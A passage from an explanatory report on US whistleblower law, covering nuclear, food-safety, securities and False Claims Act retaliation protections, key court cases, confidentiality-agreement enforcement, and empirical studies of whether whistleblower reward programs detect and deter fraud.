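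| Food-safety law, 21 U.S.C. 399d | Staff of companies that make, pack, ship, store or import food | Violations of food and drug law, to the employer, the federal government or a state attorney general; refusing to take part | 180 days | Labor Department, then federal court if it has not decided in 210 days | Job back, back pay, damages, legal costs |

Suppose an accountant who earns $150,000 a year reports her employer's false accounts, loses her job and finds no other work for two years. Under the text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, she could recover $300,000 in back pay, plus interest. If she had told the SEC before losing her job, Dodd-Frank would double that to $600,000. But under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employer cannot make workers sign away their rights under the act or agree in advance to private arbitration. Dodd-Frank has no such clause for its retaliation claims, and at least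 two federal appeals courts have sent those claims to arbitration.

The largest gap in protection is at drug makers. The food-safety provision, in the U.S. Code's *Employee protections*, protects workers who report violations of any part of the food and drug statute, including its rules on drugs, but it binds only employers that handle food. The former Abbott employee could use it because the Sturgis plant made baby formula, but a chemist who reports fabricated stability tests at a drug factory cannot. Congress could close most of this gap by extending the provision to drug and device makers. The provision is otherwise generous, covering even reports that workers make as part of their ordinary duties. This helps quality-control staff, whose employers might otherwise argue that reporting problems is simply their job.

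Drug workers therefore have to look for protection in laws written for other purposes. For example, Dodd-Frank does not protect a nurse at a small private clinic who emails the FDA about invented patients in a trial, because she has not reported to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley may apply to the clinic if it works for a public company, but she would have to show that she reasonably believed she was reporting fraud on shareholders or something similar. The False Claims Act would protect her only if she had been trying to stop false claims on public money, and she may have been thinking only of the patients. State law may protect her, depending on the state.

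A nuclear worker is much better protected because two agencies can act on the same dismissal. The Labor Department can order her employer to rehire and compensate her. The NRC cannot, but it can punish the company under its employee protection rule, 10 CFR 50.7. The eCFR's parallel rule for uranium enrichment plants lists the possible penalties as suspension or revocation of the operator's certificate and fines on the operator or its contractors. Under the same rule, protected activity does not automatically make a worker immune from dismissal for legitimate reasons.

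Congress also separated the employment dispute from the safety question. Under section 211, as reproduced in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, the NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a worker's retaliation complaint is pending. If the Labor Department finds no retaliation, the NRC may not count that finding when it decides whether the hazard exists, since a worker dismissed for a legitimate reason may still be right about the hazard.

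### Telling the boss or telling the regulator

Most workers tell a manager first, and courts once disagreed about whether the law protected those who told no one else. In the 1980s, a federal appeals court in the South held that the nuclear provision protected only workers who had contacted the government. Two other appeals courts disagreed, and the NRC sided with them in *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations*, reasoning that the law also covered purely internal safety reports. Congress settled the matter in 1992 by adding notice to the employer to the list of protected acts.

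In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not cover employees who report only within their company. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, a company that owns data centers, said that it had dismissed him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. The SEC had interpreted Dodd-Frank as protecting people like him, but the Court relied on the statute's definition of a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a violation "to the Commission".

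The ruling follows the statute's text closely, but it fits badly with how insiders tend to report. According to the National Law Review, about 85 percent of SEC award recipients by then had first raised their concerns inside the company. If their employers had fired them after they did so but before they reported to the SEC, they would have had no Dodd-Frank claim.

The SEC's award rules make this period more dangerous, because their 120-day grace period for people who report internally first does not extend to Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation. If the company dismisses an employee on day 60, only Sarbanes-Oxley protects her, and she has 180 days to file a complaint. She can avoid this by writing to the SEC on the day she tells her manager, because Dodd-Frank then also protects her for what she told the manager. The safest course for her therefore gives the company no time to respond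 before she goes to the SEC, although the SEC designed its award rules partly to encourage internal reporting.

### What a worker must prove

The NRC screens retaliation complaints, which it calls *discrimination* concerns, with a four-part test described in its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. The worker must supply facts indicating that she engaged in protected activity, that someone took an adverse action against her, that the people responsible knew about the protected activity, and that it was at least part of the reason for the action. Lawyers call this a *prima facie* showing, which is enough to justify a closer look unless the employer answers it.

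Suppose the engineer who wrote the memo about the late timer works for a nuclear supplier. Three weeks later, her manager takes her off the test team and cuts her pay. The memo is protected activity because she was telling her employer about a possible violation, and the pay cut is an adverse action. The manager knew about the memo because he received it. An investigator can infer a connection from the three-week gap, although the gap doesn't prove one. If a vice president who had never heard of the memo had cut the whole department's pay, the engineer would fail the third part of the test.

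Passing this screen only gets her an investigation. To win at the Labor Department, she has to prove that her report was a *contributing factor* in the decision, though not necessarily the main one. The employer can then avoid liability by showing with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision anyway. That is a heavier burden than the usual civil standard of more likely than not. Congress put it on the employer because the employer has the personnel files and knows why it acted.

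The nuclear and food-safety laws contain this scheme, and Sarbanes-Oxley borrows it from an aviation statute. Dodd-Frank and the False Claims Act do not use it. They forbid punishment "because of" a protected act, and several appeals courts have read the False Claims Act's version to mean that the worker must show she would have kept her job if she had said nothing. These two laws, which provide double back pay, can therefore be harder to win under.

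#### Murray's bond research

Trevor Murray wrote research for the bank UBS on bonds backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to certify that his published reports expressed his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the bank's trading desk had pressed him to slant his research in their favor. The supervisor soon recommended that the bank remove him or move him to a job without the certification duty. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, shortly after a strong performance review, and he sued under Sarbanes-Oxley. The bank said it was cutting jobs during a difficult period.

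A jury awarded Murray about $900,000. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that he had to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). It held that a worker must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer was hostile toward him. An employer that moves a whistleblower because it thinks he would be happier in a job without reporting duties has still treated him differently for reporting.

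This matters for filed evidence because a company can usually get rid of an inconvenient expert without being angry at him. It can decide that he is a poor fit or that the trading desk has lost confidence in him. The nuclear and food-safety laws use the same contributing-factor language, so courts will probably read them the same way.

Murray won on that point, but in February 2025, 13 years after UBS dismissed him, the appeals court threw out the verdict a second time, by two votes to one. The judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect" the decision, and the majority thought this allowed the jury to find for Murray even if his report had not actually affected it.

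### Agreements that keep people quiet

An employer can also prevent a report by making workers sign a promise not to talk. SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without approval from its lawyers. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from reporting, but it treated the wording itself as a violation.

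The largest penalty for breaking this rule alone is the $18 million that J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay in January 2024. It had asked hundreds of retail clients who received credits or settlements of more than $1,000 to sign agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency themselves. This would have blocked most tips, since the SEC cannot ask about a problem it doesn't know exists. In September 2024, seven public companies agreed to pay more than $3 million in total for having workers sign away their right to an award. Those workers could still report fraud, but they had much less reason to take the risk.

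In January 2025 the investment firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million, mostly for leaving known weaknesses in its computer trading models uncorrected for years. The SEC also charged the firm under Rule 21F-17 for requiring departing employees to declare that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. An employee who had gone to the SEC would have had to lie or reveal that she had reported. In its report to Congress for fiscal 2025, the SEC described no case under the rule and no retaliation case, but the Two Sigma settlement fell within that year, so the omission does not mean that enforcement had stopped.

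The NRC has an older ban. Under its rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), no agreement affecting employment, including one that settles a retaliation complaint, may discourage a worker from protected activity. Including settlements matters because a company that pays an engineer to drop her complaint has an obvious reason to ask her to keep quiet about the plant too. The SEC's rule is broader in one respect, since it also covers customers and investors. The FDA has no general rule of this kind, but a 2016 trade-secrets law gives drug company employees some protection. It shields a person who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

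### What happens to the complaints

Of every 100 discrimination concerns that reactor workers brought to the NRC in 2024, 41 passed the four-part test. By the end of April 2025, the agency had closed about 11 of those 41. In nine of the 11, the worker withdrew after being offered mediation or an investigation. About 30 were still open, and the NRC had not substantiated any of the 2024 concerns.

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because an investigation can take up to a year and most of the serious cases had not finished. The 59 cases that failed the test and the withdrawals are firmer evidence. More than half of the workers who thought their employer had punished them for raising a concern could not supply the facts needed to start an investigation. The NRC does not explain why others withdrew. They may have found new jobs, settled privately, or decided that a year of waiting was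 not worth it.

Mediation gives some workers a quicker way to resolve a retaliation complaint. The NRC offers it before it investigates, and in 2024 it made 18 offers, of which eight led to mediation. By mid-April 2025, one of the eight had settled and two were still open. Over a longer period, about half of mediated cases have settled. A worker may well prefer a payment now to a finding next year, but the NRC stops looking into the retaliation once the parties settle, so it never decides whether the company punished her for speaking up, which her colleagues may want to know.

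Saint Lucie, where most operators would not raise safety concerns with their managers, also shows how much the test can miss. Workers there raised six discrimination concerns in 2024, three of them involving the operations department. The NRC closed all six without substantiating any, and two of the workers chose not to pursue theirs. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received*, which counts only cases that passed the test, lists 88 at 32 operating sites between January 2022 and June 2026, none of them at Saint Lucie. Workers can have good reason to keep quiet even if nobody can prove that a particular manager punished a particular person.

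The NRC's criminal investigators opened 23 discrimination investigations in fiscal 2025, up from 11 in fiscal 2021, according to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. They closed 25 in fiscal 2025, two-fifths of all the investigations they finished that year. The office does not publish how many of the 25 confirmed retaliation, and none of the five cases it highlighted concerned retaliation.

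#### Sarbanes-Oxley's first three years

Law professor Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined the Labor Department's decisions in whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley. In the law's first three years, OSHA found for the worker in 13 of the 361 cases it decided (3.6 percent). Workers who took their cases to the department's administrative judges won six of 93 (6.5 percent).

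These rates do not measure how often employers retaliate. Filing a complaint with OSHA is free, so it attracts weak claims, and an employer facing a strong claim has a strong reason to settle before a decision. But Moberly also found that many workers lost on legal points that had little to do with why they were dismissed. Some had missed the deadline, then 90 days, and others worked for companies the law did not cover. He argued that OSHA had also misapplied the burden of proof, to the workers' disadvantage. Congress fixed some of these problems in 2010 by doubling the deadline to 180 days and clarifying that the law covers subsidiaries whose results appear in a public company's accounts.

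The Labor Department's annual totals since then, which cover more than 20 whistleblower laws, are similar. OSHA finds for the worker in at most a few percent of the cases it closes, and settlements are several times as common. Investigations are also slow. Section 211 gives the department 30 days to investigate a nuclear worker's complaint, but the department's inspector general reported in 2020 that OSHA took an average of about nine months to close a whistleblower investigation.

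#### People who won

For a 2010 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had brought successful qui tam suits against drug companies. Twenty-two were insiders, and 18 of those had first tried to fix the problem within the company. Most of the insiders said their employers had then put pressure on them. At least eight described the financial consequences as devastating, and 13 of the 26 reported health problems they attributed to stress. After taxes and legal fees, their awards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of about $3 million.

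Everyone in this group had won, so the study leaves out people whose suits failed and who probably fared worse. Most of the cases also concerned marketing and prices, not false data. The study is still a useful check on the statutes, because many of these people went through years of hardship even though they had the law on their side and eventually received a large sum. A right to reinstatement does little for someone who no longer wants to work there, and none of the five laws requires other companies in the industry to hire them.

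If outcomes like these discourage people from reporting, the regulators lose evidence, which is a question for research on how such programs perform.

### Staying anonymous

Since the legal remedies are slow and uncertain, an insider may be better off if her employer never learns who she is. The SEC offers strong secrecy. Under the U.S. Code, its staff may not disclose information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower". The main exception is a public proceeding in which the law entitles the defendant to the information. The SEC can also share it with prosecutors and other regulators, who must generally keep it confidential, though prosecutors can use it with witnesses and grand juries in a criminal case. The NRC's exceptions, described earlier, are broader because they include its own investigations of wrongdoing.

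But anonymity makes it harder for investigators to use a tip. The Quad Cities complaint was anonymous, so the NRC had nobody to ask for the missing details. The letter about Maine Yankee was also anonymous, but it named the computer program and the power levels. An insider who knows exactly which calculation is wrong can put the necessary details in one letter, but a guard who has seen colleagues asleep may not know which details an inspector will need.

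The SEC rewards whistleblowers who stay in contact. In one fiscal 2025 case it awarded about $12 million to a group who had met its staff many times and whose help had widened the investigation and the charges. It could have held few of these meetings with people who had sent one unsigned letter and then cut off contact. Some of the group had suffered hardships because of their reports.

Insiders can answer a regulator's questions without giving their names. Thakur emailed the FDA under a false name and kept answering its emails. A lawyer who submits an anonymous tip to the SEC can pass questions and answers between its staff and the tipster. This arrangement seems the best compromise for a complicated accounting case, though a worker without a lawyer cannot use it. Most nuclear workers who report to the NRC instead give their names and rely on the agency to keep those names from the company.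 Anonymous tips are among the least common kinds the NRC receives.

Anonymity can also weaken a retaliation claim. The NRC's test requires that the people who punished a worker knew about her protected activity. If she successfully hides her identity and then loses her job, the company can truthfully say that it did not know she had complained. If the company guessed, she has to prove it, perhaps with an email in which a manager asks who could have known about a missing test. The engineer who signed her memo about the timer is easier to punish, but she can at least prove that her manager had read it.

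## Do whistleblower programs detect and deter more misconduct?

Agencies usually defend their whistleblower programs with counts of tips, cases and awards. These counts can't show whether a program reduces fraud, because they include only the frauds that somebody caught. The number of detected cases depends on both how many frauds occur and the chance of catching each one. Suppose 100 companies file false accounts in a year and the regulator catches 30 percent of them. A new award program then raises the chance of detection to 40 percent, and a quarter of the cheating companies stop because they fear that an employee will report them. The regulator catches 30 companies both before and after the program, even though fraud has fallen by a quarter.

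| | Before the program | After the program |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 100 | 75 |
| Chance of catching each one | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Cases | 30 | 30 |
| Frauds nobody catches | 70 | 45 |

Judged only by the number of cases, the program would seem to have achieved nothing. A rise in cases is just as hard to interpret. If the program had deterred nobody, the regulator would have brought 40 cases, which would look like a success even though just as many companies were cheating. It would also have brought 40 cases without the program if the number of frauds had grown from 100 to about 133.

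Researchers therefore need a way to estimate how many frauds go undetected. Three finance economists, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 to do this. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to search the old accounts for problems. More frauds surfaced among those clients than among other companies, and the economists attributed the difference to the extra scrutiny. They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about one in ten large US public companies is committing securities fraud in any given year. Their estimate of undetected fraud would be too high if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies to begin with, but they looked for signs of this and found little evidence.

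Most of the other studies below instead look for traces that fraud leaves whether or not anyone catches it, such as an odd pattern in a company's accounts or a jump in Medicare's spending.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) tried to establish who first exposes a fraud. From 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, they kept those against large US companies and dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. The frauds are "alleged" because nearly all of these companies settled without admitting anything. For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find who started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. They credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing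 Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press usually calls the Enron whistleblower.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own governance uncovered the problem. Employees exposed 17 percent of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers exposed between 14 and 15 percent, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors about 10 percent, and the SEC 7 percent. The employees' share may be too low, because some of the journalists probably had undisclosed tips from insiders.

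Employees often learn about fraud by doing their jobs, while short sellers have to dig through public accounts to find it. But employees who know about a fraud don't necessarily report it. Of the employees who reported fraud and gave their names, 82 percent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

Dyck and colleagues tested whether money makes a difference by comparing health care with other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so an insider there can often seek a reward through a qui tam suit. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. The researchers found no sign that employees report more in regulated industries generally, and they could not explain the gap by health care companies having fewer layers of management. A smaller share of shareholder suits was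 frivolous in health care than elsewhere, which counts against the idea that rewards had merely attracted bad claims.

The comparison is suggestive, but the sample is small. Only 27 of the cases began with an employee, and the published percentages imply that only about 20 of the 152 frauds were in health care. Employees could also account for a larger share of the health care cases without coming forward more often, if stock analysts and journalists find false Medicare bills harder to spot than false earnings.

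The same study found no effect from the protections that Sarbanes-Oxley gave employees in 2002. Over the same period, auditors' share of detections rose from 6 to 24 percent. The data ended only two years after the law passed, so this is weak evidence that protection fails. The result fits Moberly's finding that workers who complained under the act in its first three years almost always lost.

### What a whistleblower adds to a case

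Insiders can also help after a case has begun. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) compared SEC and Justice Department cases with and without whistleblowers. They identified most of the whistleblowers from retaliation complaints that workers had filed with OSHA, which must pass such complaints to the SEC.

According to the magazine CFO, the study covered 658 cases, 22.5 percent of which involved a whistleblower. In those cases the government was 8.5 percent more likely to impose a financial penalty on the company and 6.6 percent more likely to obtain criminal sanctions against employees. The predicted penalty for a company rose from $8.7 million to about $30 million, and the predicted prison sentence from 22.5 months to 41.9. The researchers urged caution about the penalty and sentence figures because a few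 enormous cases can greatly shift the averages.

The main difficulty is selection. People may be more willing to risk their careers to report a huge fraud than a small one, and a huge fraud would draw a large penalty even without their help. To address this, the study controlled for the factors that the SEC and the Justice Department say they weigh, including the harm to innocent people, how widespread the complicity was, and whether the company cooperated. It could not control for everything a prosecutor knows, such as how damning the internal emails were.

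The timing of the complaints also makes it harder to tell whether whistleblowers lead to stiffer penalties. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports that in 135 of the 148 whistleblower cases, the worker complained after regulators had started looking, so only 13 whistleblowers could have been the original source. The researchers also couldn't see whether the SEC or the Justice Department had used the information in any particular complaint. A big scandal leads to many dismissals, and the more people a company dismisses, the more likely it is that one of them files a complaint with OSHA. The link between whistleblowers and stiffer penalties may therefore exist partly because severe cases produce more whistleblowers.

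The published article reports that regulators begin proceedings sooner when a whistleblower is involved. An earlier draft, as JD Supra summarized it, found that whistleblowers prolonged the whole process by ten months on average. These findings can both be true because they concern different stages of a case. Regulators discovered the misconduct sooner when the whistleblower was the original source, but proceedings tended to take longer when the whistleblower came forward later, perhaps because the new information gave investigators more to check.

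### Do companies behave better afterwards?

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, also used the OSHA complaints, which POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* says covered 317 public companies between 2003 and 2010. Compared with control companies, these companies misreported their finances less after an employee's allegation and became less aggressive about avoiding tax. The improvement lasted at least two years beyond the year of the complaint.

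Something other than deterrence could still explain this. Employees are more likely to complain when misconduct is at its worst, and anything measured from its worst point tends to improve. Some of the companies probably also had new managers or an SEC investigation by then. The study also can't show the effect of a whistleblower program, because every company in the United States was subject to the same law. Wilde measured the effect of a complaint at companies whose workers had alleged retaliation. He could not observe workers who reported quietly and kept their jobs.

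*The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017), a working paper on tax havens, has a cleaner comparison, although it concerns stolen data and not a government program. It reports that customers suddenly pulled deposits out of tax havens after the first leak of client information from a bank in one of them. Banks with known links to tax evasion lost market value, with the largest losses at the most heavily involved banks, while banks with no known links lost none. The reaction to later leaks was similar but smaller.

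#### Dodd-Frank and the state pension funds

The SEC's award program is harder to evaluate because it applied to all public companies at almost the same time in 2011, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, noticed that some companies had already been subject to something similar under state law. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own general versions of the False Claims Act. A state's pension fund owns shares in many companies, so an accounting fraud at one of them can count as a fraud against the state, and an insider who reports it can earn a reward.

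The study used companies that such pension funds owned as the control group, on the reasoning that Dodd-Frank changed little for them. The remaining companies faced paid whistleblowers for the first time. After 2011 the likelihood of fraud at these companies fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to the control group, depending on the statistical model. The study also examined the state laws, and the likelihood of fraud fell by 11.5 percent after a company became exposed to one. The effect was larger where the state offered whistleblowers more money, which makes it more plausible that the rewards caused the decline.

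"Likelihood of fraud" here means the F-score, a formula that other researchers had built by studying companies the SEC had accused of misstating their accounts. A company scores high if its figures look like theirs, for example because customers' unpaid bills are growing unusually fast. Its score can fall because its business has changed, even if it is no less likely to commit fraud. Because the formula is based on frauds the SEC caught, it may do badly at recognizing the kind the SEC misses. The two groups of companies may also have differed in other ways that mattered after the financial crisis. On the other hand, the control group became subject to Dodd-Frank too, and if the law reduced fraud at some of those companies, the comparison understates the effect.

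Berger and Lee concluded that the program prevents fraud at 1.9 percent of large companies. They got this figure by multiplying the midpoint of their own range, 17 percent, by a rough estimate from Dyck, Morse and Zingales that 11.2 percent of large public companies are engaged in fraud. I would not rely on the result, because the multiplication assumes that a 17 percent drop in the score means 17 percent fewer frauds, which nobody has shown.

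Lee (2017), the dissertation that preceded the article, found that the state laws reduced the probability of fraud by 7 percent and that exposure to whistleblowers lowered audit fees by 5 percent. The article reported a larger effect for the state laws and found no effect of Dodd-Frank on audit fees. Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu also concluded that the Dodd-Frank program had made companies' reporting less aggressive, based on accruals, the adjustments that record income or costs in a different period from the cash, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence than one measure alone, though managers who wanted to look honest could improve both.

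#### Medicare

The largest estimate of deterrence comes from health care. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) studied four groups of qui tam (whistleblower) suits over Medicare, the public health insurance program for older and disabled Americans. The defendants paid $1.9 billion in settlements. He estimated that Medicare saved another $18.9 billion in the five years after the first suits because doctors and hospitals stopped billing in the way the whistleblowers had described.

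Medicare has a record of every bill, so Leder-Luis could observe the spending directly, but he had to estimate what it would have been without the lawsuits. He used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of other kinds of spending chosen to match the suspect kind as closely as possible before the lawsuit. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the lawsuit. Fraudulent spending often grows explosively, and few legitimate kinds of care grow like that at the same time, so he also allowed controls that had grown in a similar way some years earlier or later. Where a cheaper treatment replaced the suspect one, he subtracted its cost from the savings.

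Nearly all the savings come from one of the four groups. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed price for most patients and adds an "outlier" payment for extremely expensive ones. Hospitals found they could trigger these payments by manipulating their reported costs. Whistleblowers sued Tenet Healthcare, a large hospital chain, on November 4, 2002, and it eventually paid $788 million. The deterrence estimate for outlier payments is $17.46 billion, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025). The other three groups together therefore saved about $1.4 billion on settlements of roughly $1 billion, which is still a good return but far below ten to one.

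It is also doubtful how much of the $17.46 billion the whistleblowers deserve credit for. A stock analyst had publicly questioned Tenet's outlier payments a week before the suit, and Medicare rewrote the payment formula in 2003. Qui tam suits begin in secret, so other hospitals must at first have been reacting to something else. The synthetic control can't separate the effect of the lawsuit from those of the analyst's report and the new formula.

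In one of the smaller groups, whistleblowers accused Allergan, the maker of Botox, of promoting it for headaches, a use the FDA had not approved, and of telling doctors to disguise this on their bills. After the settlement, the FDA approved Botox for migraines. Some of the spending that the suits deterred was therefore for treatment that the FDA later judged worthwhile.

Leder-Luis chose the four largest groups he could trace in Medicare's data, which account for about 7 percent of all health care settlements from whistleblower suits. Smaller cases may deter less, and only 35.7 percent of health care suits in his wider dataset recovered any money. But the federal government spent less than $108.5 million on all such suits in 2018, so even the $1.4 billion would have covered more than a decade of costs at that rate. He notes that he measured the benefit of particular cases, not the difference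 between having a whistleblower law and having none.

Losses to fraud in federal health programs far exceed what is recovered. *Fighting Health Care Fraud* (Leder-Luis 2026), the slides from a September talk, puts the losses at probably $100 billion or more. By then Leder-Luis was also deputy executive director of a White House task force on fraud, though he noted that the talk did not represent its views.

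### Do rewards attract good tips or bad ones?

Larger financial incentives led employees to file more whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act, according to a 2021 study by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos. They used court records to compare suits in which the law offered whistleblowers more or less financial incentive to sue. With larger incentives, the government spent longer investigating the suits and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. Those shares should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted baseless suits, as critics of rewards worry it does.

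A settlement is an imperfect sign that a case has merit. Leder-Luis notes that a nervous company may settle a frivolous case and that a whistleblower may drop a good one because it costs too much. The result also may not carry over to the SEC. A qui tam suit needs a lawyer, who usually gets paid only if the suit succeeds and so turns away weak cases. Sending the SEC a tip costs nothing, so weak claims are less likely to be screened out first, as its two most prolific tipsters illustrate.

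Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of money because the researcher controls everything else. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran one in which a participant playing a manager could break the rules, benefiting the "firm" at the expense of other people in the experiment, and an employee could report it. Financial rewards made employees considerably more likely to report. The researchers found no substantial loss of employees' motivation to report for its own sake, which is a common objection to paying people for doing the right thing. Employees reported less when others could judge them and the public did not realize how much harm the misconduct caused. However, participants in a laboratory don't risk their careers, and the rewards are small.

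In a survey experiment that Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel published in 2010, offering a small reward sometimes made people less willing to report misconduct when they already felt a strong moral duty to do so. This is a reason for programs to offer either large rewards or none.

Scheetz and Wall gave office workers and managers descriptions of a fraud and varied whether it was big enough to qualify for an SEC award. People who knew about the Dodd-Frank rewards appeared more inclined to delay reporting. In follow-up interviews, many of them were confused about whether the award depended on the size of the fraud or of the sanctions, even with the text of the provision in front of them. The study measured only what people said they would do about an imaginary fraud, but the finding is consistent with the flaw in the award formula described earlier, under which an accountant can gain by letting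 a fraud grow.

Leder-Luis's model shows how the formula distorts which frauds people report. A whistleblower and her lawyer will sue if

$$\pi \, s \, R > C_w$$

Here π is the chance of winning, *s* is her share, *R* is the amount the government would recover, and *C<sub>w</sub>* is what the suit costs the two of them, including damage to her career. With a 40 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent share and a recovery of $5 million, she can expect $400,000. If their costs come to $500,000, she stays silent. But her calculation leaves out society's gain from the future fraud that the suit would prevent. If ending the practice would save Medicare $50 million over the next decade, the suit is well worth bringing, but nobody brings it. A share of past losses gives too little reward for reporting a small fraud that has just begun and would go on for years.

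The right-hand side of the inequality matters as much as the left, and a government can lower *C<sub>w</sub>* without paying any awards. In a separate paper, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied increases in state unemployment benefits, which reduce the income lost with a job. When benefits rose, workers sent OSHA more complaints about safety hazards. States that raise benefits may differ from others in unobserved ways, and reporting a missing guard rail takes less courage than accusing a chief financial officer. But this is one of the few findings about safety, and it supports the NRC's approach of making it less dangerous to report.

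### What happens to internal reporting

Before the SEC adopted its award rules in 2011, many companies warned that employees would bypass internal hotlines and go straight to the government for the money. That would be a loss, because a manager can often correct an error within days.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published the best evidence on the value of internal hotlines in 2020. A company that runs hotlines for other firms gave them records of more than a million internal reports from over 900 US public companies. Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20 percent less in settlements over the next three years. Stubben and Welch concluded that heavy hotline use is a healthy sign. The comparison is between companies, so good management may explain both the higher use and the fewer lawsuits.

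This study shows the value of internal reporting but doesn't measure whether rewards reduce it. The high share of SEC award recipients who had first reported inside their companies doesn't settle the question either, because it leaves out everyone who never won an award and there is no equivalent figure from before 2011. Rewards could even strengthen internal reporting, since managers have a reason to listen to an employee who can earn millions by going to the SEC. Berger and Lee assume something like this when they suggest that companies tighten their controls to find a fraud before a whistleblower reports it. I find this argument about incentives more persuasive than the warnings of 2011, but there is little data on either side.

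### Who wins the awards

Rewards have also created a business for law firms. In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, law professor Alexander Platt used records he obtained from the SEC to study who represented award winners. He found that much of the money went to clients of a few law firms that appear in the program repeatedly, some of which employ former SEC officials.

This pattern may have an innocent explanation. These firms commonly take around a third of any award and nothing if the client loses, so they have a strong reason to pick only good cases. SEC staff receive tens of thousands of tips a year and would sensibly start with those from lawyers whose earlier tips proved reliable. But the same pattern would appear if staff paid more attention to former colleagues, and the SEC redacts so much of its award orders that outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Either way,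 an accountant who writes to the SEC by herself probably has a worse chance than one with the same evidence and a well-known lawyer. The NRC's program has no such intermediaries because nobody can earn a fee from it.

### The British dispute over rewards

Some American advocates treat it as settled that rewards work. In *Why Whistleblowing Works*, Kohn (2024), who represents whistleblowers for a living, begins by asking why whistleblowing has been so effective against fraud, without first asking whether it has been. British regulators started from the opposite position.

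In July 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervise British financial firms, advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. After visiting the American agencies, they reported no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures. They said rewards would help only the few people whose tips led to large fines, would need a costly bureaucracy, and could undermine companies' internal systems. They also feared that people would entrap colleagues or make malicious reports, and that defense lawyers would attack any witness who stood to profit from a conviction. *Money talks*, in which the law firm WilmerHale discusses whether to import the American model, also describes clear drawbacks in criminal cases.

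The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London research institute that works on security and financial crime, argued in a December 2024 report that well-designed rewards would help British agencies fight economic crime. The report, Eliza Lockhart's *The Inside Track*, drew largely on the experience of the North American programs.

The regulators' claim was already too strong in 2014, because Dyck, Morse and Zingales had published their health care comparison four years earlier. It is much weaker now that Berger and Lee, Leder-Luis, and Dey and colleagues have published their studies, the last of which directly contradicts the claim about quality. The regulators' point about criminal trials has held up better, because none of these studies measures how juries judge paid witnesses.

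American results may not hold in Britain. American awards come out of very large penalties, and Berger and Lee found that the deterrent effect of the state laws grew with the size of the incentive. A modest, capped British reward might deter much less. A scheme that Britain's tax authority launched in November 2025 may provide some British evidence. It pays 15 to 30 percent of the extra tax collected when a tip brings in at least £1.5 million. The tax authority also publishes a yearly estimate of all unpaid tax, including what nobody has detected. The estimate is imprecise, but researchers can compare the number of cases with it.

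### Evidence beyond financial fraud

Almost all of this evidence concerns company accounts or bills to the government. Researchers study these because thousands of companies publish accounts in the same format and Medicare keeps records of billions of bills, so fraud can be detected statistically. The same methods don't work for reactor safety analyses or drug applications, because there are few of them, each one is different, and the evidence that would reveal a false result usually stays in the company's files. Leder-Luis had to leave out allegations of falsification that didn't show up in Medicare's bills. Ranbaxy's invented stability data wouldn't have shown up either, since a bill for one of its pills looks like any other bill.

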